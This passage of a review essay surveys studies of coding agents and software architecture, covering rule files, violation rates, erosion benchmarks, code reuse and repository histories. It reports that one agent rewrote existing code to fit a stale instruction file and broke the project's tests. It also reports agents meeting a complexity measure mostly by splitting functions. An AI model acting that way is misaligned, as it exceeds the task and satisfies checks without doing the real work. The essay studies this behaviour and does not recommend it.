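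Only four rules held when written and later failed the program's check. The usual gap between rule and code therefore looks more like a team writing down the architecture it wants than like erosion, Perry and Wolf's term for changes that violate an architecture the code once followed. Ghimire and Damian call rules that state a desired architecture aspirational. Several describe a move away from an old library, and rules about libraries were broken from the start more often (24 per cent) than rules about dependencies between a project's own parts (15 per cent). The team removing MUI, a library of interface components, eliminated nearly half its forbidden imports during the study. These files therefore mix prescriptive and descriptive architecture in a single list.

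### When the rule and the code disagree

A new employee who reads the `encoding/json` rule and then finds 107 imports that break it can ask a colleague whether the rule still applies. An agent can't tell from the rule in its instructions and the imports in the code. New code should follow the rule if the team is still working towards it, but match the existing code if the team has abandoned it.

Most context files offer little help in telling these apart. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) examined the agent instructions of popular GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found that 74.0 per cent of the directives had no stated reason.

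Two other studies from October 2026 tested which signal agents follow, using coding conventions instead of dependency rules. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the context file prescribed one convention and all the code used another. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages while the code used a logging library. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol followed the file in 90.1 per cent of their choices.

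Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned it in only two of 80. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents receive the two sources. The model receives a context file as an instruction, but it receives code as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give tool output lower priority than instructions, so that malicious text hidden in a file can't take control of the agent.

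When there is no written rule, agents tend to follow the patterns in the existing code. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol on choices such as whether to return an identifier as a number or as text. When all the existing examples went against the models' usual choice, agents followed the examples in 359 of 360 trials. The examples had most influence when they were in the part of the program the agent was extending. Agents adopted a pattern 96 per cent of the time when three files in that part used it, but only 4 per cent of the time when the three files were for a similar feature elsewhere.

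A written rule reversed the result if it included a statement that it took priority over existing code. In a smaller test with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol, agents given such a rule produced working code in the requested form in 59 of 60 trials, compared with 38 of 60 for agents given only a sample of the desired code. In four open-source repositories, a rule in the context file raised the figure from 0 of 120 trials to 117.

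This helps a team whose code does not yet follow its rule, but hurts a team that has abandoned its rule. Xu and Wu's remedy is to add a sentence to the user's instruction file that gives existing code precedence over documentation. The addition raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent and stopped the rewriting. In the Go project, however, the same sentence would probably lead agents to add a 108th import of `encoding/json`, so no general order of precedence works for both cases.

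The better remedy is to mark goals as goals. Ghimire and Damian recommend stating the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. If two of the clinic's older pages still queried the database, its owners could write:

```
Goal: web imports only service, not data or domain (R1).
Not there yet: web/history.py and web/invoices.py import data.
New code must follow the goal, even where nearby code does not.
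```

The last line adds the priority statement that worked for Zhu and colleagues. It may work less well for dependency rules, because choosing text over a number takes an agent no extra work, while obeying R1 can require writing a new function in service.

### Why architectural rules are scarce

Most context files include something about architecture, but few contain dependency rules that a program can check. The 184 rules came from about 3 per cent of the projects in the sample.

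Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, found a similar gap between the rules developers value and the rules they write. They sorted 7,310 rules from 83 projects built with AI-based editors such as Cursor, using data up to October 2025, and surveyed 99 practitioners. The practitioners rated system architecture the most important of 25 kinds of rule, at 4.25 out of 5, but it accounted for only 2.67 per cent of the rules. Workflow conventions, such as running the tests before each commit, were the largest group at 9.29 per cent but among the lowest rated.

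The way people write rules may explain the gap. About 72 per cent of the practitioners had an AI generate rules and then refined them, and 48 per cent added rules when the AI made a mistake. A badly formatted file annoys a developer straight away, but a page that queries the database directly looks fine, so nobody thinks to write R1. The 2.67 per cent may understate the share of architectural rules, since some probably fall under other headings, such as design principles or directory structure. Half the projects also had only one developer.

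Cai and colleagues also measured compliance before and after people added or changed a rule. They used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to judge up to five commits on each side of 160 such changes, and average compliance rose from 49 to 72 per cent. For system architecture, it rose only 3.33 percentage points, from about 72 per cent. Developers may have corrected the code by hand in the same commits, so these figures do not show that agents obeyed the new rules.

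Of the practitioners surveyed, 78 per cent said that AI errors prompt them to change their rules. The broken rules in Ghimire and Damian's sample seldom match that description, because the code that broke them was usually older than the context file.

Context files have other faults. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 files from popular projects and reported that 91 had at least one of six "configuration smells". These are signs of a badly written instruction file, not architectural smells such as cycles.

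The most common smell was lint leakage, where a context file repeats rules that a linter already enforces. Ghimire and Damian advise enforcing important rules with a linter, but this would create the smell unless the team then deleted those rules from the context file. Deleting R1 would save space, but an agent would then learn of the rule only after breaking it.

Of the 100 files, 42 had context bloat, defined as 200 lines or more. That limit comes from Anthropic's advice to users, but McMillan's experiment found no loss of compliance with a simple rule in files of up to 500 lines. Contradictions within a file are a more serious fault. A language model reported conflicting instructions in 28 files, and a person confirmed 16 of these. The file for Inkline, a library of interface components, gave two different folders for new components.

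### How many rules a program could check

The 18 per cent figure applies only to rules that a program can check. Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences stating a dependency rule but could check only 176 of them (49 per cent). Some of the others named parts of the system that did not match any folder. R3 would not be among the 357, because it restricts where a decision belongs, not what a file may import. Nobody knows how often semantic rules like R3 are true when teams write them.

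Translating the rules into checkable form also introduced errors. Of the 51 rules that the program reported as broken from the start, 15 had a checkable form that did not match the sentence or missed a stated exception, even though Ghimire had already reviewed all the translations once. R1 could easily be mistranslated this way. It begins with "of the other three packages", and a translation without those words would forbid files in web from importing one another, so a page that follows the rule would fail the check.

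Mistakes in translating rules into checks often cause false alarms, so they are more common among the rules that fail. In a sample of 80 rules that passed, Ghimire found only two whose translation did not fully express the original sentence. When a new check fails on its first run, a team automating its own rules should therefore suspect the translation as well as the code.

### Agents' commits and other commits

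To see who breaks the rules, Ghimire and Damian examined every commit that changed a file covered by a rule after the rule was written. They counted a commit as agent-assisted if it carried a visible trace, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, an agent's account or a link to an agent's pull request. They excluded commits by dependency-updating bots and commits that only moved a forbidden import from one file to another.

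| | Agent-assisted | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Commits that changed covered files | 1,728 | 5,752 |
| Reported by the program as adding a violation | 7 | 23 |
| Confirmed by a person | 5 | 9 |
| Confirmed violations per 100 commits | 0.29 | 0.16 |

The rate for agent-assisted commits is about 1.8 times the rate for other commits. One of the five confirmed cases imported a GUI toolkit into a layer that was not supposed to use it. Another used an interface library directly instead of through the project's own wrapper.

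The difference is only about two commits. Agents helped with 23 per cent of the 7,480 commits, so at equal rates they would account for about three of the 14 violations, but they accounted for five.

Comparing commits within each project accounts for some projects attracting more violations than others. This gives an odds ratio of 2.6, where 1 would mean no difference. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.7 to 10.2, so the data are consistent with anything from slightly fewer violations by agents to ten times as many. Only eight of the 51 projects with both kinds of commit had any confirmed violation. Ghimire and Damian roughly estimate that a study would need about 54,000 commits, seven times their sample, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1.8-fold difference.

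The data on repairs support the same conclusion. Agents had helped with two of the 29 commits that removed forbidden imports, but would have helped with about seven if agent-assisted commits had removed them at the same rate as other commits. This gives some reason to doubt that agents will clean up the damage with little effort. But a team has to ask for a repair, and the data don't show how often teams did.

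The group of other commits also contains some agent work. In a check of 53 of them, three had an agent trace that the detection had missed, and agents that leave no trace can't be detected this way. Zarzycki also warns that such markers capture only part of AI-assisted work. This mixing makes the groups look more alike than they are. If a third of the other commits were agents' work, with the same violation rate as the detected agent commits, the rate for people alone would be 0.09 per 100 commits, and agents would break rules about three times as often. The one-third share is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the actual share.

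Other biases are harder to predict. The comparison counts commits without adjusting for how much code each one changed, so agents would look worse if their commits were larger. The history includes only what reached the project's main branch, after any review, so it doesn't show how often reviewers stopped a violation. The commits also date from early 2026 or before, so none of the models current in December 2026 wrote them.

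Even so, the study measures how often changes break rules, which the surveys and smell counts from before agents did not. About one in 350 commits visibly made with agents broke a checkable rule, compared with about one in 640 other commits. Both rates are far lower than the failure rates in experiments such as Canedo's, where agents built whole systems under rules that one feature made awkward to follow.

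At these rates, a team that makes ten commits a week to covered files without agents would add about one violation every 15 months. A team whose agents make a hundred such commits a week would add about 15 violations a year, mostly because of the larger number of commits.

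## Does structure decay as agents build on their own code?

Ghimire and Damian treated each violation as a separate event when they measured commit rates, so the rates don't show whether damage accumulates as agents build on earlier code.

Researchers can't observe decay in a single task either, because the task ends before anyone has to change the code again. They need to have the agent make a series of changes to one program, building on its earlier code each time.

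### Programs that keep growing

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 36 programming problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and extends its own code. It starts every checkpoint with no record of any earlier conversation and never sees the tests.

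One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first version searches only Python files for exact text or simple patterns. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. The specification describes only the commands and their output, so the agent chooses the internal design. If it scatters assumptions about Python throughout the first version, it has to rewrite much of the program at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

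Orlanski and colleagues had 15 models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, work on problems in Python. No model solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best. At 14.8 per cent of checkpoints, it passed every test, including those carried over from earlier checkpoints.

### The erosion score

The benchmark has its own definition of erosion, which is narrower than the one architects use. It measures how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complex functions. The starting point is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds one. Orlanski and colleagues then give every function a complexity mass that also reflects its length:

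mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

The erosion score is the share of the total mass held by functions with a complexity above 10. Take a program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| B | 5 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| C | 5 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |

Only A is above the threshold, so the score is 200 / 250 = 0.8. If a programmer split A into three functions with complexities of 7, 7 and 8, the score would drop to 0, although the program would still have the same decision points.

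The score rose in 77 per cent of trajectories, each of which is one model's run through one problem. The average number of complex functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function grew from 27.5 to 69. For example, the `main` function in forge, a command-line program by Opus 4.7, began with 38 lines and a complexity of 13. By the eighth checkpoint it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, partly because the agent had replaced a standard library for reading command options with its own loop. The loop handled seven options with nearly identical code, which the agent never moved into a shared function.

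A second score, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of wasteful code. It rose in 75.5 per cent of trajectories.

### Agents' programs and people's repositories

Orlanski and colleagues computed the same scores for 473 open-source Python repositories, using up to 30 commits from the history of each.

| | Human repositories | Agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
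| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 53% | 77% |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.005 | 0.026 |

The human average was similar for hobby projects and for those with more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, so the gap doesn't come from comparing agents with only the best-maintained code.

The comparison still has serious weaknesses. Nobody asked people to solve the 36 problems. The repositories are mostly established projects, while the agents' programs are new and unreviewed, and a young program might concentrate its complexity in a few functions whoever wrote it. The steps also differ, since a checkpoint adds a batch of features, while almost any amount of work could fall between two sampled commits. The fivefold difference in growth is therefore a rough indication at best. The most useful human figure may be the 53 per cent, which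 means that in a typical repository the score is about as likely to fall as to rise.

It is also unclear how much a high erosion score matters to the next agent. A program's erosion had almost no correlation with its pass rate at the following checkpoint (−0.018). Its correlation with the cost of that checkpoint was 0.167, compared with 0.502 for the program's length alone.

### Better instructions and newer models

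Instructions reduced the level of erosion more than they slowed its growth. Orlanski and colleagues tried two alternative prompts on three OpenAI models. In one, they instructed the agent to avoid overlong functions, deep nesting and other signs of "slop", and in the other they required a plan before any code. The anti-slop prompt lowered average erosion from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT-5.3 Codex, from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT-5.5.

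In most cases the code then deteriorated about as fast as before. At the agents' usual growth of 0.026 per checkpoint, code that starts 0.2 lower reaches any given level about eight checkpoints later, which is the length of the longest problems in the benchmark. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The prompts also raised costs by 12.1 per cent on average and lowered the share of fully solved checkpoints by 2.4 points (anti-slop) and 3.6 points (planning).

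Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard has results for newer models, but not yet for GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Effort | Checkpoints solved (%) | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | very high | 16.3 | 0.559 | 0.158 |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 14.8 | 0.701 | 0.229 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | medium | 14.8 | 0.704 | 0.218 |
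| GPT-6 Sol | very high | 13.3 | 0.754 | 0.363 |
| Opus 5.5 | medium | 14.3 | 0.700 | 0.347 |
| Opus 5.5 | very high | 12.8 | 0.495 | 0.240 |
| Fable 5.1 | very high | 13.3 | 0.467 | 0.240 |
| GPT-5.5 | high | 14.8 | 0.494 | 0.319 |
| Opus 4.7 | high | 8.2 | 0.760 | 0.481 |

Verbosity has clearly fallen, and GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort is below the human average of 0.19. Erosion has not fallen in the same way. Fable 5.1 has the lowest erosion of the new models, but the older GPT-5.5 was nearly as low, and GPT-6 Sol is about as bad as Opus 4.7. Raising Opus 5.5's effort cut its erosion by almost a third but quadrupled the cost per checkpoint. These figures are averages over all checkpoints, so they don't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse as it grows.

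### What the erosion score leaves out

The erosion score measures complexity inside functions, not layering. Adding fifty more handlers like the clinic's `upcoming_page`, each breaking R1, would lower a program's score because they would increase its total mass without adding any complex functions.

Architectural smells at least concern dependencies. However, *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), a study of Java repositories, treats the density of these smells as only a proxy for architectural erosion.

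The score also ignores where in a program the complex functions are. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* shows how much this omission can hide. In its experiment, Opus 4.8 worked on two versions of a sample application for a veterinary clinic, adding sixty business rules to a single address in each, one at a time. In the version built with Spring, a common Java framework, a new rule is normally one more statement in an existing method. In the version built with OfficeFloor, it is a new function connected to the others in a separate wiring file.

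When agents had no instructions beyond the change requests, the whole-application erosion scores were 0.087 for Spring and 0.126 for OfficeFloor, but this difference could be due to chance. For the class that handles the requests, the same formula gave 0.204 for Spring and 0 for OfficeFloor. About 34 per cent of all changes to the Spring version were in one file, compared with 11 per cent for OfficeFloor. The author works for OfficeFloor, so the choice of measures that favour it is somewhat suspect. But the arithmetic is sound, and a team would want to know whether every new rule ends up in the same class.

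Even after sixty changes, both whole-application scores are also far below SlopCodeBench's average of 0.68. The languages and tasks differ, so this isn't a fair comparison. One plausible reason for the gap is that Opus 4.8 started from an application that people had already structured, while SlopCodeBench agents start from an empty folder.

### Measuring the code while the agent works

An agent receives a prompt's advice once per checkpoint. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested giving feedback more often. A program measures the code after every turn in which the agent changes it. The agent then receives a short list of the functions it just edited whose complexity is above 6, with a request to bring them under that limit. A comparison group received the same general instructions equally often, without the measurements.

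The study, from November 2026, used four small current models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. These are the average erosion scores at the end:

| Model | Reminder only | With complexity reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | 0.004 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | 0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | 0.001 |

With the reports, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, so the growth that Orlanski and colleagues could rarely stop with prompts almost disappeared. For Haiku 5.5, the repeated reminder alone accounted for most of the reduction, lowering the score by 0.383 compared with no message.

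Much of the improvement came from splitting functions, the same change that takes function A's score from 0.8 to 0. Chapados and colleagues merged single-use functions back into the code that called them in both groups, and only 8 to 18 per cent of the difference between the groups remained for the three models other than Haiku. Some of the simplification was real, since total branching in those models' programs fell by 14 to 21 per cent.

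Although the code was simpler, none of the four models showed a detectable change in the share of hidden tests passed. One analysis suggested a small drop when the agents also received test coverage reports. Chapados and colleagues expect the benefit of simpler code to appear in much larger programs, which they have not yet tested.

This is good evidence for part of the enforcement view. An automatic check that runs during the work can hold a structural measure steady throughout a series of changes. The experiment also shows that agents satisfy the measure they are given, so a team has to choose a measure close to what it cares about. The same mechanism could report a forbidden import after each turn, but the experiment did not include this.

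### Writing the same logic twice

Under R3, decisions about cancellation fees belong only in domain. An agent that writes a second fee calculation instead of calling the existing one breaks that rule, so duplicated logic bears more directly on architectural invariants than function complexity does.

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) measured such duplication with a benchmark called RepoReuse, which consists of 75 chains of five tasks in established Python libraries. The reference solution to each task calls existing functions, some from the original library and others that the agent should have written in an earlier task. The study tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3, each in two agent programs, for a total of 3,000 task attempts.

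The agents' rate of reusing their own earlier functions fell from 83.9 to 69.1 per cent by the fifth task, even though they had found the code. Every combination of model and agent program opened at least 98.9 per cent of the relevant functions, and the task description listed them and encouraged reuse. The agents did read less of the library's own code, going from 83.6 per cent of the relevant functions in the first task to 35.4 per cent in the fifth.

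After the first task, 13.8 per cent of the chains contained at least one function whose logic the agent had largely rewritten instead of calling it. By the end, 50.8 per cent did, while pass rates hardly changed. The measure is cumulative, so it can never go down. If agents duplicated something in 13.8 per cent of chains at every step, independently of what had happened before, about 52 per cent of chains would contain a duplicate after five steps. Duplicates accumulate, but these totals give no clear sign that each one makes the next more likely.

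Ma and colleagues had no human comparison, and they judged reuse against a reference solution written by another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent with a different but reasonable design could therefore lose points. The duplicates are harder to explain as reasonable design choices, because the agent's code counts as a duplicate only if it calls at least 80 per cent of the same functions as the existing code it bypasses.

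### The same task on human code and on agent code

None of these experiments shows whether agents' code is harder to build on than people's. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with chains of two changes. The researchers took tasks from four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and deleted the bodies of selected functions while leaving their names and inputs. An agent then wrote the missing code. They kept the agent's version if it passed the project's existing tests but did not already solve the benchmark's issue.

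This produced two working versions of the same project, one with the original human code and one with the agent's. The same model then tried to resolve the benchmark's issue in each. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each model's success rate was on the agent-written version, for tasks that all four models could attempt.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
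|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success was 1 to 13 points lower on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, higher in three and equal in one. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, an ICML 2026 conference abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, says that agent code "consistently" leads to more failures, which is a little too strong. The FeatBench row deserves little weight because it covers only 16 tasks, so a single task makes a difference of 6.2 points.

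In 454 cases, a model succeeded on one version of the code and failed on the other. It succeeded on the human version in 64.3 per cent of these cases, well above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The average loss was largest for refactoring tasks, at 8.2 points, and smallest for bug fixes, at about 4.

The human code had an advantage because the maintainers wrote the issue and its tests for that code, which may also have been in the models' training data. The models are also old now, and each attempted every task only once.

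### Why complexity explains so little

Patel and colleagues then looked for features that predicted which version would succeed. Differences in complexity and length between the agent's and the human's first change did not predict this. But when the agent had changed how the code checks its inputs or handles errors, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high.

Suppose the clinic system's function for listing appointments raises an error if the client doesn't exist, and an agent rewrites it to return an empty list. All the existing tests pass. The next agent adds a page that relies on the error to detect mistyped client numbers, so when a receptionist mistypes one, the page shows that the client has no appointments.

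Such changes are only a small part of the explanation. A language model examined the failures on agent code and could trace the failed test to such a change in 20.6 per cent of cases. All the features together, including task difficulty, accounted for little of the variation.

The weak result for complexity is consistent with two other studies. In SlopCodeBench, erosion was almost unrelated to the next checkpoint's pass rate, and Chapados and colleagues removed nearly all the erosion without making the programs more correct. Over short series of changes, complexity and erosion scores seem to predict poorly whether the next change will work. They may still matter to people who have to read the code, but none of the three studies tested this.

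The experiment provides little evidence about architectural invariants. People had already decided where each function belonged in the system before the agents filled it in, so most of the structure was fixed from the start. Two changes are also too few to show a trend.

### Whole systems written by agents

Two studies examined complete systems in which an agent had chosen much of the structure. For *Beyond Functional Correctness* (April 2026), Kashif, Li and colleagues used the code editor Cursor to build ten applications, including an online shop and a learning platform. One researcher directed the work feature by feature, tested each part and reported faults, but wrote no code. The applications averaged 16,965 lines and met 91 per cent of their requirements.

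The analysis tool CodeScene found 1,305 design problems in them, or nearly eight per thousand lines. The most common were duplicated code (383 cases), overly complex methods (377) and overlong methods (171). For example, a vocabulary app generated easy, medium and hard quizzes using six methods with about 150 duplicated lines and only 30 unique ones. Another tool, SonarQube, reported 3,193 problems, not counting the third of its original warnings that the researchers discarded as false alarms.

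Kashif and colleagues conclude that the applications violate separation of concerns, but they infer this from overall complexity rather than from which parts import which. They also had no human-written applications for comparison, and they let Cursor choose the models automatically, so it is unknown which models wrote the code. The study describes well what such systems contain after a careful, supervised build, but it can't show whether people would have done better or whether the code got worse during the build.

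*AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) reports that more capable models write more bloated and tightly coupled code, a finding that Ghimire and Damian cite. If this were true in general, better models would make the problem worse. The evidence comes from two experiments, only one of which compares models.

In that experiment, five models solved 90 programming-contest problems, each in a single file. A tool then counted code smells, of which overlong methods were the most informative. The second prompt added a coding template and general standards.

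| Author | Overlong methods, basic prompt | Overlong methods, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 11 | 13 |
| People | 1 | 1 (same solutions) |

The larger Qwen model wrote more overlong methods than the smaller one, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a flagship model at the time, wrote fewer than the smaller Qwen with the basic prompt. Zhu and colleagues observe that weak models' code can also look tidy because the models give up early. Method length doesn't measure coupling, and they excluded the tool's main coupling measures from this experiment because the tool raised too many false alarms. The result also doesn't show that detailed prompts are useless, because the template included an instruction to put the core logic in one method and none to keep methods short.

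The other experiment did examine architecture, but with only one model, Qwen3-Coder 480B. The model worked in MetaGPT, a system that gives several agents roles such as architect and engineer, and produced five applications at four levels of detail. Frequent problems in these 20 programs included functions with too many branches, related functions scattered across files, and unstable dependencies. Zhu and colleagues call this a "modular mirage", in which the agents divide the code into files without giving each file a coherent job.

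They also report a correlation of 0.94 between a program's length and its number of architectural smells, and interpret this as structure decaying as programs grow. But they counted total smells rather than smells per line, so the correlation would be just as high if every thousand lines contained the same number. The four levels don't clearly show decay over time either, because each prompt asked for the entire application again.

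More capable models don't consistently write more bloated code. On SlopCodeBench, OpenAI's models solved more checkpoints between GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.5 while their average erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49, but erosion rose to 0.75 with GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic's Opus models stayed between 0.70 and 0.76 from version 4.5 to 4.7, and Opus 5.5 scored either 0.70 or 0.495 depending on its effort setting. These scores only measure structure within functions, so whether newer models couple modules more tightly remains untested.

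## What happens to real repositories after agents arrive?

An experiment shows what an agent does when it works alone. In a real project, people choose the agent's tasks, review some of its changes and write part of the code themselves, so its behavior may do more or less harm than in a benchmark. Several research groups have looked for that harm in the histories of public repositories. Ghimire and Damian could count breaches of written rules, but they found too few to tell whether agents and people differed. The other groups had no record of the design the owners wanted, and measured warnings, complexity or architectural smells instead.

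### Comparing one change with another

Code tends to grow more complex whether or not an agent works on it, so a before-and-after comparison overstates the agent's effect. Comparing projects that use agents with projects that don't is also unreliable, because the two groups may have differed from the start. The difference-in-differences method combines both comparisons by measuring how much more one group changed than the other over the same period.

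Suppose a group of projects averages 200 warnings per project when it adopts an agent and 260 six months later. Similar projects without agents go from 180 to 210 over the same months. The adopters gained 60 warnings and the others gained 30, so the method's estimate of the agent's effect is the difference, 30 warnings. The initial gap of 20 does not affect this estimate.

The method assumes that the adopters would have changed as much as the other projects if they had never adopted an agent. Nobody can observe this, but researchers make the assumption more plausible by matching adopters with projects of similar size and activity, and by checking that the two groups followed similar trends in the months before adoption. Neither step helps if another change, such as a new maintainer or a planned rewrite, coincides with adoption.

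Projects also adopt agents in different months, which can distort results from older versions of the method. The main studies here use a newer version by the economists Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess. It estimates how each project normally behaves from the months without an agent, predicts how each adopter would have continued without one, and subtracts that prediction from what happened.

### Architectural smells in 151 Java projects

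Larsen and Moghaddam applied the method to architecture in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*. They compared 74 open-source Java projects that had adopted an agent with 77 similar projects that had not. A project counted as an adopter from the first month it contained an agent's configuration file or a commit naming an agent as co-author. Of the adopters, 44 used Claude Code, 15 Cursor, 14 GitHub Copilot and one Codex. The projects were about six years old and had 45,000 lines of code on average.

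Each project contributed up to 13 monthly snapshots, covering the month of adoption and the six months on either side. The tool Arcan analysed 1,811 snapshots and counted the same four smells that Sas and colleagues tracked at ASML: cycles, hubs, unstable dependencies and god components. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if agents had no effect.

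| Measure | Change due to adoption | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Total smells | +1.1% | 0.82 |
| Lines of code | +12.8% | 0.003 |
| Packages | +9.7% | 0.032 |
| Smells per thousand lines | −6.7% | 0.004 |
| Smells per package | −3.1% | 0.064 |

The adopters' code grew faster than the other projects' code, but their number of smells did not grow faster, so their smell density fell. This can happen without anyone repairing the architecture. If a system has 100 cycles in 50,000 lines and grows to 56,000 lines, its density falls even though all 100 cycles are still there. Larsen and Moghaddam warn that reporting density alone would invite the headline that AI tools improve architecture.

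The first two rows of the table imply a larger fall than the fourth. Density is smells divided by lines, so it should change by a factor of

1.011 / 1.128 ≈ 0.90

which is a fall of about 10 per cent. The published figure is smaller because the researchers analysed the logarithm of density plus one. They added the one because some snapshots contain no smells and zero has no logarithm. The typical project had 3.0 smells per thousand lines. A 10 per cent fall takes 3.0 to 2.7, but it takes 3.0 + 1 to only 3.7, which is a fall of less than 8 per cent. In projects with lower densities, the added one hides more of the change. When Larsen and Moghaddam left out the snapshots without smells and used the plain logarithm, density fell by 13.0 per cent.

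### How much the steady count can show

The result is some evidence against rapid structural decay. Larsen and Moghaddam had expected smells to increase. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption (*p* = 0.90), as the method requires. But the 95 per cent interval for the change in smell count runs from a fall of 8 per cent to a rise of 11 per cent, so a moderate increase remains possible.

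The total is also mostly a count of cycles. An average snapshot had 333 cycles and fewer than ten of any other smell, so a change in one of the rarer smells would barely affect the total. The cycles were mostly between classes (57 per cent), not packages. Unstable dependencies, in which a package relies on another that is more likely to change, rose by 5.8 per cent. The *p* for this increase is 0.032, but it rises to 0.128 after correction for the greater chance of a false positive when testing four kinds of smell. If later studies confirm the increase, it would suggest that agents tend to import whatever package is convenient, even if it changes often.

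Six months is a short time to observe this kind of damage, since half of the cycles between components at ASML lasted longer. The fall in smell density grew from 5.5 per cent one month after adoption to 9.5 per cent in the sixth month and was still growing, so the data don't show whether the number of smells eventually catches up with the growth in code.

Larsen and Moghaddam also lost 29 of their 180 matched projects. Five had no usable history, and Arcan failed on every snapshot of the other 24, often because it ran out of memory. Those 24 were mainly the largest projects, where layering probably matters most, and 16 of them were adopters. Under the most pessimistic assumption about the missing projects, the fall in density shrinks to 2.3 per cent, which could be due to chance.

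The most important limit is that Arcan had no specification of the intended design, so the smell count would not have changed even if agents had broken a rule like R1 in every page handler. Many architectural safeguards exist to catch violations that a smell detector misses, so Larsen and Moghaddam go further than their data allow when they conclude that their findings do not support stronger safeguards in the short term. The result also applies only to established projects, where people had set the module boundaries before the agent arrived.

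### Warnings and complexity after Cursor

Measures of the code inside modules look worse. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted the AI-based editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects. It dated adoption by the first Cursor configuration file in each repository. Nearly half of the projects were written mainly in TypeScript, and half were less than about a year and a half old.

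In the first month, projects that adopted Cursor added several times as many lines as expected. The extra output disappeared after two months, but the effects on quality lasted. The tool SonarQube reported 30 per cent more warnings than expected and 41 per cent more cognitive complexity, a score that rises with branches, loops and nesting. The increases were larger in projects where the people who had edited the Cursor files wrote most of the commits, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused them.

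Both measures are totals for the whole codebase, so they rise when a project simply gains code. He and colleagues therefore fitted a second model that accounts for each project's size and recent history. In that model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by 9 per cent. This figure is not directly comparable with the 41 per cent, because the second model starts from the previous month's complexity and so measures something closer to an immediate effect than a total one. The results still suggest that much of the increase came from writing more code, and only part from writing worse code.

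In a sample of 195,010 SonarQube warnings, the largest increases were in naming, leftover code such as unused variables, complexity and style. New warnings about class design, the category closest to architecture, rose from 4.5 to 7.9 per project per month. This breakdown has no comparison group, so some of the increase may have happened without agents.

The size of the effect, and perhaps its existence, depends on the statistical method. He and colleagues report three versions in an appendix:

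| Method | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Borusyak and colleagues (main result) | +30.3% | +41.6% |
| Two-way fixed effects (older method) | +18.5% | +26.0% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | −10.5%, not significant | −3.8%, not significant |

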